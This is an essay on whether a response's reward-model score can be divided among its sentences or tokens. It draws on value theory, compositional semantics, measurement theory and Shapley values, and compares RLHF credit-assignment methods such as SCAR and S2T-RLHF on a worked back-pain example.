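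Brown expects the objection that it is cheating to work out the values of the parts from the values of the wholes, because the parts should explain why the whole is good. He replies that the demand for explanation is a different and much stronger claim, and that it is implausible for propositions because their smallest parts contain the least information.

A further assumption does limit the values of wholes. Some philosophers think a proposition and its negation must have opposite values, so if one is worth 3, the other is worth −3. Together with the better rule, this means the values of all the wholes must add up to zero. But subtracting the average from every value meets that requirement, and turns Brown's 6, 4, 2 and 0 into 3, 1, −1 and −3. The ranking and the gaps stay the same, as they do when a trainer shifts all of a reward model's scores by the same amount.

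The other half of the argument is that only the values of complete things matter in practice. A thing is complete, in Brown's sense, if it can exist without being part of something larger. "Either you win the lottery or you are killed" is incomplete, because it can be true only if one of the more specific claims is true. Whether you would want it to be true depends on which one that is. Nobody has to choose the vague claim by itself, so its value has no practical importance.

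If only the wholes are complete, only their values matter, and additivity doesn't restrict those, so the question whether value is additive is empty. Material objects are different, because their parts are complete too. A painter who dislikes a picture but likes one corner of it can cut out that corner and keep it. Additivity is therefore a substantial claim about paintings, and Brown thinks it is implausible. Two halves of a painting may be good together because of a contrast that neither has on its own.

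### Sentences and tokens

Brown doesn't discuss language models, so applying his condition to them is an inference from what he says about paintings and songs. A singer can perform the vocal part of a song alone, and a chatbot can send sentence A alone. A judge can score that sentence, and an editor can keep it and cut the rest of the answer. The value of a sentence by itself can therefore matter, and it makes sense to ask whether such values add up to the score, though they don't for the back-pain answer.

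Few tokens can stand alone like this. "Yes" can be a complete answer, and so can "7" if the question is about arithmetic. But nobody needs to know how helpful a comma, the word "with", or half of the word "ibuprofen" would be as an answer. If a trainer gives such tokens numbers that add up to 10, many other sets of numbers would also add up to 10. The trainer couldn't tell which set was right from the scores of complete answers, and commas have no separate scores to check against. If the only aim is to make the numbers add up, the choice between these sets is a matter of convention.

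Tokens don't exactly fit Brown's definition of an incomplete thing. Nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red, but a comma can appear alone on a page. A token is more like a very small patch of a painting. Brown says in a note that asking what such a patch is worth may be pointless, because nobody can look at it as an artwork in its own right. There is no exact size at which a patch or a piece of text becomes too small. Even sentence B is a doubtful case, since its "it" refers to nothing when B stands alone. The invented judge gave B 1 point, but another judge might reasonably refuse to score it.

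A token with no value of its own can still make a large difference to an answer. "Not" is useless as advice about a sore back, but without it in sentence B, the chatbot would have told the reader to take ibuprofen with blood thinners.

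## When judgments of wholes do fix the contributions of parts

The word "not" is no use as advice by itself, but every English speaker knows how it changes a sentence. Nobody could learn this by studying the word alone, so people must learn it from sentences that contain it. People therefore seem to work out what words contribute from what they know about whole sentences. A trainer who has only a single score for the whole would like to work out what its parts contribute in the same way.

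Most theories of meaning assume that language is compositional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), this means that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. The usual evidence is that people understand sentences they have never encountered before. For example, a reader can understand "The book thief steals short books first because they fit better in a coat" without help, but might need help with a single new word, such as "lugubrious".

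On a more precise version of the principle, replacing part of an expression with a synonym should not change the meaning of the whole. If "biblioklepts" means "book thieves", for example, then "biblioklepts steal" means that book thieves steal. But Carla may believe that book thieves steal without believing that biblioklepts do, because she doesn't know the word. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases refute the principle or only show that exact synonyms are rarer than they seem.

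### From sentences back to words

Compositionality derives the meaning of a whole from its parts, but a trainer needs to work from the whole to the parts. In 1884 the logician Gottlob Frege suggested that words have meaning only within a complete sentence. In 2001 the logician Wilfrid Hodges proved that, under certain conditions, the meanings of sentences determine which of their parts are synonyms.

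Kupffer (2008), in *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A language has two predicates, P and Q, and two names, a and b. Each of its four sentences stands for a piece of fruit:

| | a | b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | apple | apple |
| Q | pear | pear |

Replacing a with b never changes the fruit, so a and b are synonyms, but P and Q are not synonyms because replacing P with Q always changes the fruit.

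Hodges's general rule works the same way. Two expressions have the same value if swapping one for the other never turns a meaningful sentence into nonsense and never changes what a sentence means. Westerståhl, in *On the Compositional Extension Problem*, sets out the conditions under which this rule extends the meanings we already know to the rest of the language:

- Every expression is part of something whose meaning we know.
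- The known meanings obey the substitution principle.
- Known synonyms can replace each other without producing nonsense.

If these conditions hold, there is exactly one way to complete the list of synonyms. Suppose two people follow Hodges's rule but disagree about whether the words p and q are synonyms. The person who says they aren't must have found a sentence in which swapping p for q makes a difference. But the rule allows the other person to call them synonyms only if there is no such sentence, so one of the two has made a mistake.

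Some languages have no compositional completion. To adapt one of Westerståhl's examples, suppose that "a" and "b" mean the same, and that "old b" means the same as "c". Then "old a" must mean the same as "c", so "I saw old a" must mean the same as "I saw c". If speakers already use those two sentences with different meanings, no compositional account can fit what they say. English also sometimes breaks the third condition. Although "likely" and "probable" mean almost the same, we can say that Jacques is likely to leave but not that he is probable to leave.

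Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't define the parts as a dictionary would. Hodges pointed out in *Compositionality is not the problem* (1998) that the principle concerns only when two expressions have the same meaning, not what that meaning is. The table of fruit, for example, shows that a and b are synonyms, but not what either means.

The result also depends on which sentences the language contains. If Kupffer's language gained a predicate R, with Ra standing for a plum and Rb for a cherry, a and b would stop being synonyms, even though the four old sentences would keep their meanings. This matters for a dispute about the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist translating an unknown language from scratch. He thought the linguist could translate simple reports, such as a remark that a rabbit is passing, by watching when people agree with them, but that conflicting translations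 of the rest of the language would fit everything the speakers did. Werning, in *Compositionality, Context, Categories and the Indeterminacy of Translation*, used Hodges's theorem to argue that the meanings of the simple reports fix the meanings of the words in them. Kupffer replies that they fix only which words are synonyms within those reports, and that two such words might differ in meaning in the rest of the language. That seems right to me, and it gives Quine's view some support.

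How we divide a sentence into parts also matters, and Werning notes that an expression's grammatical parts depend on the grammar we adopt. First-order logic, the standard formal language of logicians, is an extreme case. In *Determinate Compositionality*, Trueman considers it obviously compositional but finds that it fails the standard definition of compositionality under the standard account of its grammar and meanings.

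### Contributions that depend on the context

We can apply Hodges's rule to scores if we treat an answer's score as its meaning. In the back-pain example, sentence C (the good wishes) has the same value as no sentence, because adding or removing it never changes the score. Sentences A (the ibuprofen) and B (the warning) have different values, because A alone scores 2 and B alone scores 1.

The value of a sentence is not simply its score when it stands alone. If it were, any two sentences with equal scores could replace each other. "Rest for a day or two" and A each score 2 alone, yet no sensible judge would give 10 points to "Rest for a day or two. Do not take it together with blood thinners."

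A better candidate is a function, a rule that gives an output for each input. Here the input is the rest of the answer and the output is the number of points the sentence adds to it. If v(S) is the score of an answer containing the sentences S, then A's contribution is

c(S) = v(S with A) − v(S)

The judge's eight scores determine this function for all three sentences:

| Already in the answer | A adds | B adds | C adds |
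| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A | – | 8 | 0 |
| Only B | 9 | – | 0 |
| Only C | 2 | 1 | – |
| Both other sentences | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Every figure is the difference between two scores, so anyone who accepts the scores must fill in the table the same way. A's contribution is therefore well defined, though it is a whole column rather than a single number. Thomas's argument was about dividing the 10 points, and it doesn't apply to these columns because nobody claims they are shares of a total.

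Many words also contribute something that varies with their surroundings. "Not" turns a claim into its denial, so what it adds to a sentence depends on the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from chess, where "Nb5" records that a knight moved to the square b5. The symbol alone doesn't show which knight moved or where it came from, but a reader who has followed the game from the start can tell.

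Like the synonyms in Kupffer's language, these columns depend on which wholes we consider. C adds nothing here, but it might add something in a reply to a different question. If the order of the sentences affects the judgment, the context must also include each sentence's position.

More seriously, the function summarises very little. For an answer of twenty sentences, each column would need 524,288 entries. The function also exists whatever scores the judge gives, even if she picks them at random, so we learn nothing about her from its existence.

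### Decompositions that always succeed

Semanticists ran into the same difficulty. Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that a theorist who is free to invent the grammar can make the meanings of any language compositional, provided that a computer program could list its sentences. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, kept the grammar and changed the meanings instead. He replaced the meaning of each expression with a table. The table for an expression s contains its old meaning, m(s), and also an entry for every expression t that can follow it. If μ(s) is the new meaning of s, the tables satisfy two equations:

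μ(s t) = μ(s)(μ(t))

μ(s)(s) = m(s)

The first equation lets us find the meaning of a whole by looking up the second part in the first part's table. The second equation lets us always recover the old meaning. This works even for idioms. A high wall is a wall of great height, but the high seas are the open sea, so "high" doesn't seem to contribute the same thing to both phrases. Zadrozny gives "high" one entry for walls and another for seas, so the idiom is no longer an exception. He concluded that the usual definition of compositionality is formally vacuous, since any assignment of meanings can satisfy it.

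Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, thought this proved very little and showed that a much simpler trick also works. Each expression's new meaning is a pair of the expression itself and its old meaning. No two expressions then have the same meaning, so there are no synonyms to swap that could change the meaning of a larger expression. He objected that Janssen's proof ignores the grammar the language already has.

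Westerståhl argued that real disputes about compositionality start from meanings that people want to keep. "A man is walking in the park" seems to be true in exactly the same circumstances as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park," but "He whistles" follows naturally only after the first. Someone who thinks a sentence's meaning is just the set of circumstances in which it is true has to explain this difference. Replacing every meaning with a table removes the problem but doesn't explain the difference.

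Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, answered that any compositional theory must give different values to expressions that aren't interchangeable. A critic who wants such expressions to remain synonyms is therefore asking for more than compositionality. They also proved that a version of Zadrozny's tables gives the same value to expressions that are interchangeable everywhere. Both sides accept that a theorist who is free to replace the meanings can always find compositional ones from which the old meanings can be recovered. Lappin and Zadrozny conclude that compositionality is empty without further restrictions. Westerståhl thinks the principle can still fail for the original grammar and meanings.

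The same freedom exists with values and scores. Brown can make the values of his smallest propositions add up to whatever the wholes are worth, because he can choose both the parts and their values to fit.

### Choosing the form first

Zadrozny also showed that the principle has content if we limit the kinds of rule that may combine the parts. His example is the ordinary way of writing numbers. We can build any number from left to right with one simple rule, multiplying the number so far by 10 and adding the new digit. Writing a 2 after 35 gives 35 × 10 + 2, or 352.

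When we build a numeral from right to left, the amount a new digit adds depends on how many digits follow it. A 3 adds 30 in front of 7 but 300 in front of 52. Zadrozny proved that no polynomial in the new digit and the existing number gives the right result for numbers of every length. For example, 7 and 07 are the same number, but writing a 3 in front of them gives 37 and 307.

We can restrict the left-to-right rule still further, to the form

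p × (number so far) + q × (new digit) + r

Three examples are now enough to find p, q and r. Since 00 is zero, r is 0. Since 01 is one, q is 1, and since 10 is ten, p is 10. Every other number is then a test the rule could fail.

We can treat the back-pain scores in the same way. Suppose each answer's score is a starting score, plus a fixed amount if it contains A and another if it contains B. The scores for the blank page, A alone and B alone set these three numbers at 0, 2 and 1. A and B together should then score 3. The judge gave them 10, so the formula is wrong.

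A trainer could make the formula fit by adding 7 points whenever both sentences are present. But the formula would then have four adjustable numbers for four scores. It could fit any four scores, so its perfect fit would not be evidence that it describes how the judge thinks.

This changes with longer answers. Twenty sentences can form 1,048,576 answers. A formula with a starting score and one number per sentence has only 21 numbers, and adding one for every pair of sentences brings the total to 211. If a trainer could predict the other million or so scores from those 211 numbers, they would have learned a good deal about the judge.

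### What additive measurement requires

Measurement theorists have worked out when judgments of wholes can be written as sums. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a central theorem in 1960. David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky gave a general treatment in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa applied the theory to practical choices in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

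Suppose a woman ranks flats by size, commute and light, and tells us only which flat she prefers in each pair. Her preferences satisfy independence if, whenever two flats are alike in some features, her preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared features are. For example, if she prefers a large flat with a long commute to a small flat with a short one when both are bright, she must also prefer it when both are dark.

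Suppose that all three features matter to her and can vary by small enough steps. Together with some technical assumptions, independence then guarantees that we can find functions f, g and h for which

V = f(size) + g(commute) + h(light)

ranks the flats exactly as she does. It may seem surprising that we can get numbers for the parts from someone who only ranks wholes. The method is to use one feature as a ruler for another. Suppose she thinks that growing from 50 to 60 square metres exactly makes up for a commute of 30 minutes instead of 20. Suppose growing from 60 to 75 square metres makes up for the same ten minutes. The two increases in size must then be worth the same to her. By repeating this, we can mark off equal steps of value along the whole range of sizes.

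With only two features, independence isn't enough, and the theorem needs a further condition. Let p, q and r be levels of the first feature and x, y and z levels of the second. If she is indifferent between (p, z) and (r, y), and also between (r, x) and (q, z), then she must be indifferent between (p, x) and (q, y). Any sum has this property:

f(p) + g(z) = f(r) + g(y)

f(r) + g(x) = f(q) + g(z)

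When we add the two equations, f(r) and g(z) cancel, which leaves f(p) + g(x) = f(q) + g(y).

The resulting numbers are unique, except that we can multiply all the functions by the same positive number, as when we change metres to feet, and add a constant to each function. Her preferences therefore determine whether ten more square metres are worth twice as much as ten fewer minutes of travel. They don't determine how much of a flat's value comes from its size, since we could add 5 to f and subtract 5 from g without changing any ranking. We also can't measure that share by comparing the flat with one that has no size, because every flat has some.

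Sentences are easier than flats in this respect, because an answer can leave a sentence out. They are harder in another, because a sentence is either there or not, and without steps in between we can't use one sentence to measure another. Suppose the judge ranks the blank page lowest, then B, then A, then both together. Any two positive numbers reproduce this ranking if A's is larger, whether they are 2 and 1 or 1,000 and 1. The ranking is additive, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how much each sentence contributes. With more items, a ranking may not be additive at all. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found in 1959 that a ranking of all the combinations of five items can satisfy independence even though no five numbers add up to give that ranking.

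If the size of the gaps between scores is meaningful, the scores are additive exactly when each sentence adds the same number of points in every context. That number is the sentence's contribution. The back-pain answer fails this test because A adds 2 points alone and 9 when B is present.

Keeney and Raiffa describe a similar test that uses gambles. Suppose the judge can choose between two coin tosses. The first produces either the answer with both A and B or a blank page. The second produces either A alone or B alone. Each sentence has a 50 percent chance of appearing under both tosses, so a judge who valued the sentences separately would not care which toss she got. If her scores also reflect her preferences among gambles, the first toss is worth 5 points on average and the second only 1.5.

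Additivity can also hold between groups of sentences even when it fails within one of them. Suppose the user also asked when the pharmacy closes, and the sentence "The pharmacy closes at six" adds 3 points in every context. The full answer then scores 13. We can therefore attribute 3 points to this sentence and 10 to the advice about ibuprofen, but we can't tell from the scores how to divide the 10 between A and B.

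### Scores with no zero

Whether the gaps between a reward model's scores mean anything depends on how it was trained. The usual formula for turning two scores into a predicted preference is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If p is the chance that a person prefers the first response, the model can be written

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r₁ − r₂

The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds. A lead of 2 points means odds of about 7.4 to 1. We can test the model by checking whether the odds multiply. If people prefer X to Y by 2 to 1, and Y to Z by 3 to 1, they should prefer X to Z by 6 to 1.

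Suppose the back-pain scores came from a reward model of this kind. The claim that A adds 2 points alone and 9 beside B would then be a prediction about people's choices. They should prefer A to a blank page about 88 percent of the time, and A and B together to B alone in all but about one of every 8,100 comparisons. Gaps this large are hard to measure. If the gap were 8 instead of 9, people would choose B alone about once in 3,000 comparisons, so a trainer would need a huge number of comparisons to tell a gap of 8 from a gap of 9.

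The size of the gaps also depends on the formula. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone uses the bell curve instead. On his scale, the same predicted preferences put A about 1.2 points ahead of the blank page, B about 0.6 ahead, and the two together about 3.9 ahead. The interaction is smaller on this scale but remains. A weaker interaction might appear under one formula but not the other.

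Neither formula gives the scores a zero, because both use only differences. We can see what this does to percentages by adding the same number to every score in the example:

| | Blank page | A | A and B | What B adds to A | As a share of the full score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scores | 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 10 points added | 10 | 12 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 10 points subtracted | −10 | −8 | 0 | 8 | undefined |

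All three rows predict the same preferences, so no record of people's choices could show that B accounts for 80 percent of the score rather than 40 percent. But B adds 8 points to A in every row. Temperature in Celsius is similar, since 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, but a rise of 10 degrees is twice a rise of 5.

People usually compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves the scores even less constrained. Adding 10 points to every response about back pain and subtracting 4 from every poem about autumn wouldn't change any of the predicted preferences. So if a reward model gives the medical answer 10 and the poem 6, the comparisons it learned from don't show that the medical answer is better.

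Expressing a part's contribution as a percentage requires choosing a starting point. If that is the blank page, B's 8 points are 80 percent of the full answer's gain. Adding the same amount to every score, including the blank page's, changes neither this percentage nor the Shapley values, because both depend only on differences between scores. But a trainer could just as reasonably start from a stock reply such as "Please ask a pharmacist." If that reply scores 5, the full answer gains only 5 points over it, and B's 8 points are 160 percent of the gain.

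## Choosing one division by axioms of fairness

The judge's scores don't determine how to divide the 7 points that sentences A (the ibuprofen) and B (the warning) earn only together. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied the same problem for players who win more as a team than they would separately. He listed conditions that a fair division should meet, instead of looking for each player's true share, and proved that exactly one division meets them all.

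That division, the Shapley value, gives each part its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. The three sentences can be added in six orders. In half of them A comes before B and adds 2 points, and in the other half it comes after B and adds 9, so A gets 5.5. B adds 8 points when it comes after A and 1 when it comes before, so it gets 4.5. Sentence C (the good wishes) never adds anything and gets 0.

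For longer answers it is easier to group the orders by which sentences come before the one we are crediting. If v(S) is the score of an answer containing the sentences S, then

credit of i = sum over every S of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of sentences in the answer, S is any set of sentences that doesn't include i, and s is the size of that set. The factorial n! is the number of orders in which n things can come, so 3! is 6. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the sentences in S come before i. For A, the possible sets are the blank page, B, C, and B with C:

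1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × 9 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/3 × 9 = 5.5

### Four conditions and one division

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, state the conditions for players in a game. For sentences they come to this:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the score of the full answer.
- Symmetry: two sentences that add the same amount in every context get the same credit.
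- Dummy: a sentence that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if we add together the scores of two judges, each sentence's credit is the sum of its credits from the two judges.

The last condition is about adding judges. It doesn't require the sentences themselves to be additive.

We can see why only one division satisfies all four axioms by replacing our judge with three simpler ones. The first gives 2 points to any answer that contains A, the second gives 1 point to any answer that contains B, and the third gives 7 points to any answer that contains both. For any answer, their scores add up to the original score. Only A affects the first judge's score, so A must get all 2 points. Likewise, B must get the 1 point from the second judge. A and B are interchangeable for the third judge, so each must get 3.5. Additivity lets us sum these shares, which again gives 5.5 to A and 4.5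 to B. The general proof breaks up any table of scores in the same way.

If we drop any one condition, other divisions become possible:

| Rule | A | B | C | Condition it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 | None |
| Add A before B | 2 | 8 | 0 | Symmetry |
| Equal shares | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | Dummy |
| Remove one sentence at a time | 9 | 8 | 0 | Efficiency |
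| Equal shares for sentences that ever add anything | 5 | 5 | 0 | Additivity |

Additivity is the hardest of the four to defend as a matter of fairness. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and the dummy condition). It also seems odd that credit for one answer should depend on what we would say about imaginary judges.

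Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, eased both worries. He proved that the conditions need to hold only for tables we can build from the original by ignoring some sentences and adding or subtracting the results. He also proved that additivity can be replaced by strong positivity, which requires that a sentence never lose credit if it adds at least as much as before in every context. Suppose the judge came to like the warning more, and gave 5 points to B alone and 14 to A and B together. A would still add 2 points without B and 9 with it, so its Shapley value would stay at 5.5. Under the rule in the last row of the table, A's credit would rise from 5 to 7, and its fall back to 5 if the judge changed her mind would violate strong positivity.

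### Callen's answer to Thomas

Callen used the Shapley value to answer Thomas's argument that allocations are arbitrary and incorrigible. He conceded that inventing another method would not help by itself, since accountants already had too many. To justify preferring the Shapley value to all its rivals, he relied on three axioms that Jan Mossin had used in 1968 to divide the gains from mergers.

Callen restated the axioms for depreciation. If a project doesn't interact with the rest of the firm, its depreciation should depend only on its own costs and revenues. If two projects don't interact with each other, their joint depreciation should be the sum of their separate amounts. Projects with the same costs and revenues should get the same depreciation. Callen argued that if the accounting profession accepts these axioms, the Shapley value is the only valid method.

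The two projects cost $16 less together than apart, and the Shapley value gives each of them half of the saving. The larger project is therefore charged $992 of the joint cost and the smaller one $492. In the second year, the larger project's depreciation is $357, halfway between the $367 it is charged when the firm counts it first and the $346 it is charged when the firm counts it second.

The axioms make the amount well defined, in the sense that an accountant who accepts them and arrives at $380 has made a mistake that a colleague can find. But no observation of the two projects could show that the axioms are right. Another accountant might think the saving should be divided in proportion to the projects' size, and give two-thirds of it to the larger one. She would be rejecting Callen's axioms without misreading any figure in the accounts. Accountants went on proposing other rules. Balachandran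 (1981), in *Joint Cost Allocation*, combined two existing schemes into a new model and also offered a "modified Shapley Value".

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example of how the division depends on the choice of axioms. A model adds two inputs, 5 and 1, and cubes the sum to get 216. If both inputs start at zero, the Shapley value credits them with 170 and 46. A related method, integrated gradients, raises both inputs from zero together in tiny steps and credits them with 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, and the two lists differ in a single axiom.

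Callen therefore chose axioms instead of choosing a division directly. That is still an improvement, because people can discuss a general rule before they know which project or sentence will gain from it. Some axioms also follow from what we mean by credit, as the dummy condition does if credit means what a sentence added to the score. The equal split of the 7 points has weaker support, because giving B all 7 for completing the advice breaks symmetry but contradicts no fact about the answer.

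The Shapley value also leaves some reasonable questions unanswered. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares two ways of explaining why a program judged a review to be positive. One gives the average importance of each word across variations of the review, which is what the Shapley value measures. The other gives the smallest set of words that is enough for the verdict. For the back-pain answer, the smallest set of sentences that earns 10 points is A and B, and this result doesn't rank them.

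### Training a model with Shapley values

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Shapley value to train language models. The model writes a response, and a program divides it into units, which serve as the players. Each token can be a unit in very short responses, while longer ones are divided into grammatical phrases or whole sentences.

The reward model then scores partial versions of the response. Each version keeps some units in their original order and replaces the others with blank space. SCAR sets the value of having no units to 0. A program calculates each unit's credit from these scores, and the policy receives that credit as a reward at the unit's last token. For summaries, the credits replace the usual reward at the end of the response. For the other tasks, they make up 80 percent of the reward, and the remaining 20 percent still comes at the end.

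Long responses have too many partial versions to score them all, so SCAR uses an approximation called the Owen value. It sorts the units into nested groups, such as words within phrases. To find the credit for one unit, SCAR tries different combinations of the units in the same group, but keeps or removes every other group as a block. The number of versions then grows with the square of the number of units, instead of doubling with each added unit.

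In one film review, SCAR gave "moving" a credit of +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2. It gave "disturbing" −0.5 and "sit" a larger penalty of −1.8, perhaps because people often say they had to "sit through" films they disliked.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared it with giving the whole reward at the last token and with spreading it equally over all tokens. These are the average scores that the reward models gave to the trained policies on new prompts:

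| Task | Reward at the end | Equal credit | SCAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Giving helpful answers | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

A policy can learn to score higher on its own reward model without improving, so they also had other language models compare the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose SCAR's summaries over those from ordinary training 61.2 percent of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo chose SCAR's helpful answers 56.3 percent of the time. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs less computation and divides the reward according to the reward model's attention to each token. Compared with that method, the judges chose SCAR's summaries 60.3 percent of the time and its helpful answers 54.9 percent of the time.

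The finest division was not worth the extra computing time. On summaries, a thousand training steps on one graphics processor took 48 hours with tokens as units and 7 hours with phrases. The rewards were about the same, though Cao and colleagues compared only one run of each. The method also needs a judge that can score incomplete texts, which a program that only checks the final answer to a mathematics problem can't do.

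These results are good evidence that Shapley credits can help a model learn, but not that "moving" really earned 4 points, because a division with quite different numbers might train the model just as well.

### A rival rule

S2T-RLHF, the 2026 method that gives each sentence of a response a nonnegative share of the reward, sets the shares through a form of bargaining in which the sentences are the parties. In the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, the fair deal is the one that maximizes the product of the parties' gains.

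A program makes up to three versions of each sentence, each with one word deleted, and the reward model scores the response with each version in place. The program also records how much each deletion changes the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. From the scores and these changes, it estimates how strongly the reward depends on that sentence's meaning, and in what direction. The bargaining equations turn the estimates into shares. With two sentences, the shares are proportional to the strengths. If the reward depended twice as strongly on A as on B, A would get 6.67 of the 10 points and B 3.33.

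A strength is never negative, so a harmful sentence can get a large positive share if the reward depends heavily on its wording. SCAR can give such a sentence negative credit.

S2T-RLHF did somewhat better than SCAR in its developers' tests. In comparisons using one small policy, GPT-4o-mini preferred S2T-RLHF's responses 45.6 percent of the time and SCAR's 35.3 percent, and rated the rest as ties. When a reward model judged responses to five sets of prompts, S2T-RLHF won on four, two of them by less than 2 points, and lost on the fifth. Each training step took 21 seconds, compared with 27 for SCAR and 12 for ordinary training.

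The bargaining seems to have had little effect on how people would rate the responses. When the developers gave every sentence an equal share instead, the method's win rate against ordinary training fell only from 53.3 to 51.4 percent, although training became less steady. They say they chose Nash's rule because it is smooth and symmetric, and that other rules with similar properties could replace it. That is a good enough reason to use the rule in training, but it doesn't make 6.67 a better account of A's contribution than 5.5.

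### Which pieces count as parts

Even someone who accepts all of Shapley's axioms has to decide what the parts are. Suppose we cut sentence A into two tokens, and neither adds anything without the other. The text and its score stay the same, but there are now three parts that matter. B adds 8 points when both halves of A come before it, which happens in a third of the orders, and 1 point otherwise. B's credit therefore falls from 4.5 to 3.33. Each half of A also gets 3.33, so A's total credit rises from 5.5 to 6.67.

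The two halves of A and the whole of B contribute to the 7 joint points in the same way, so symmetry now gives each a third of those points. If both sentences were split into words and every word were essential, the division would depend on length. A has six words and B has eight, so A would get 3 of the joint points and B would get 4, bringing each sentence's total to 5.

Repetition has a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one input to a model changes the credit of the other inputs, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose the chatbot gives the warning twice and the judge's score doesn't change. A's credit then rises to 6.67, and the two warnings get 1.67 each, which together is less than the single warning earned.

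Grouping the pieces can prevent this, as the Owen value does for the split sentence. If the two halves of A form a group, no order can place B between them. B then adds 8 points in half of the orders and gets 4.5, as it did before the split. Cao and colleagues use Owen values to reduce computation, but here they also give a different, and probably better, division than the Shapley value of the same pieces.

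The result then depends on the groups. If a program wrongly grouped the second half of A with B, B would get 2.75. Grammar is a sensible guide to which words belong together, but it doesn't show whether the advice and the warning are two parts of the answer or a single recommendation.

Christopher Frye and colleagues suggested a different repair in 2019. They give up symmetry and average only over orders that fit what we know about causes. If one input is just a consequence of another, the cause always comes first and the consequence gets no credit. If we allowed only the order in which the chatbot wrote its sentences, A would again get 2 and B 8. Kumar and colleagues object that the credits then depend heavily on how much someone claims to know about the causes.

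### What counts as zero

SCAR gives the empty text a value of 0, but the scores of all the other texts come from a reward model, and a model trained on preferences has no natural zero. Suppose we add 3 points to every text except the blank one:

| | Original scores | 3 points added to every text except the blank one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 10 | 13 |
| Credit of A | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Credit of B | 4.5 | 5.5 |
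| Credit of C | 0 | 1 |

C, which wishes the reader well, now gets 1 point. It comes first in a third of the orders, and in those orders it gets the 3 points added to any answer that isn't blank. This doesn't break the dummy condition, because in the new table adding C to a blank page does raise the score. But the judge's preferences among actual answers haven't changed. If we had subtracted 3 points instead, C would have gotten −1 point.

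Larger shifts bring the division closer to equal shares. After adding 30 points, A gets 15.5, B gets 14.5 and C gets 10.

This is an example of a more general problem. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a model's prediction, and none to a relevant one. The paper counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. C doesn't belong to any minimal set that guarantees 13 points, since A and B reach that score without it, yet it gets 1 point.

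To fix the problem with the zero, the reward model can score the blank text too, and only the improvement over that score is divided, which puts C back at 0. Sundararajan and Najmi's version of efficiency likewise requires the credits to add up to the difference between the actual case and a stated baseline. But reward models are trained on comparisons of real responses, so the score of a blank page may mean very little.

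### What fills a gap

Measuring what A adds to B requires scoring an answer without A, and there are several ways to make one. SCAR leaves a blank where A was. Another way is to delete A and close the gap, as an editor would. Cao and colleagues say that ideally the policy would fill the gap with new text many times and the scores would be averaged, but they use blanks because blanks are practical.

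Suppose, using invented numbers, that the policy nearly always recommends ibuprofen for a sore back but often omits the warning, and that its answers score 6 on average. If we keep A and let the policy write the rest, the average is 7, because the warning is still often missing. If we keep B instead, the average is 9, and if we keep both, it is 10. Keeping C again makes no difference.

| What fills the gaps | A | B | C | Sum |
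| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 10 |
| New text from the policy | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Both rows are Shapley values, and each satisfies all the axioms for its own table of scores, but A looks more important in one row and B in the other. The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen the table.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in explanations of machine-learning models. Many researchers had cited Shapley's theorem to defend their methods, but they removed inputs in different ways and so obtained different values. One common way to remove inputs is to average the model's output over the recorded cases that have the same values for the remaining inputs. In one of their examples, a model ignores the input x and returns the square of the input y. Both inputs equal 5 in the case being explained, and x equals 5 only in that rare case, so knowing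 x is enough to identify the case and therefore y. As a result, the averaging method gives x half of the credit for the output.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace each missing input with its value in a chosen baseline, which gives x no credit. They prove that only this method satisfies a longer list of axioms. The baseline can be chosen to suit the purpose. For example, someone refused a loan can't become younger, so a useful baseline would keep her age and change only what she could change. Sundararajan and Najmi admit that sometimes no baseline stands out, and suggest averaging over many.

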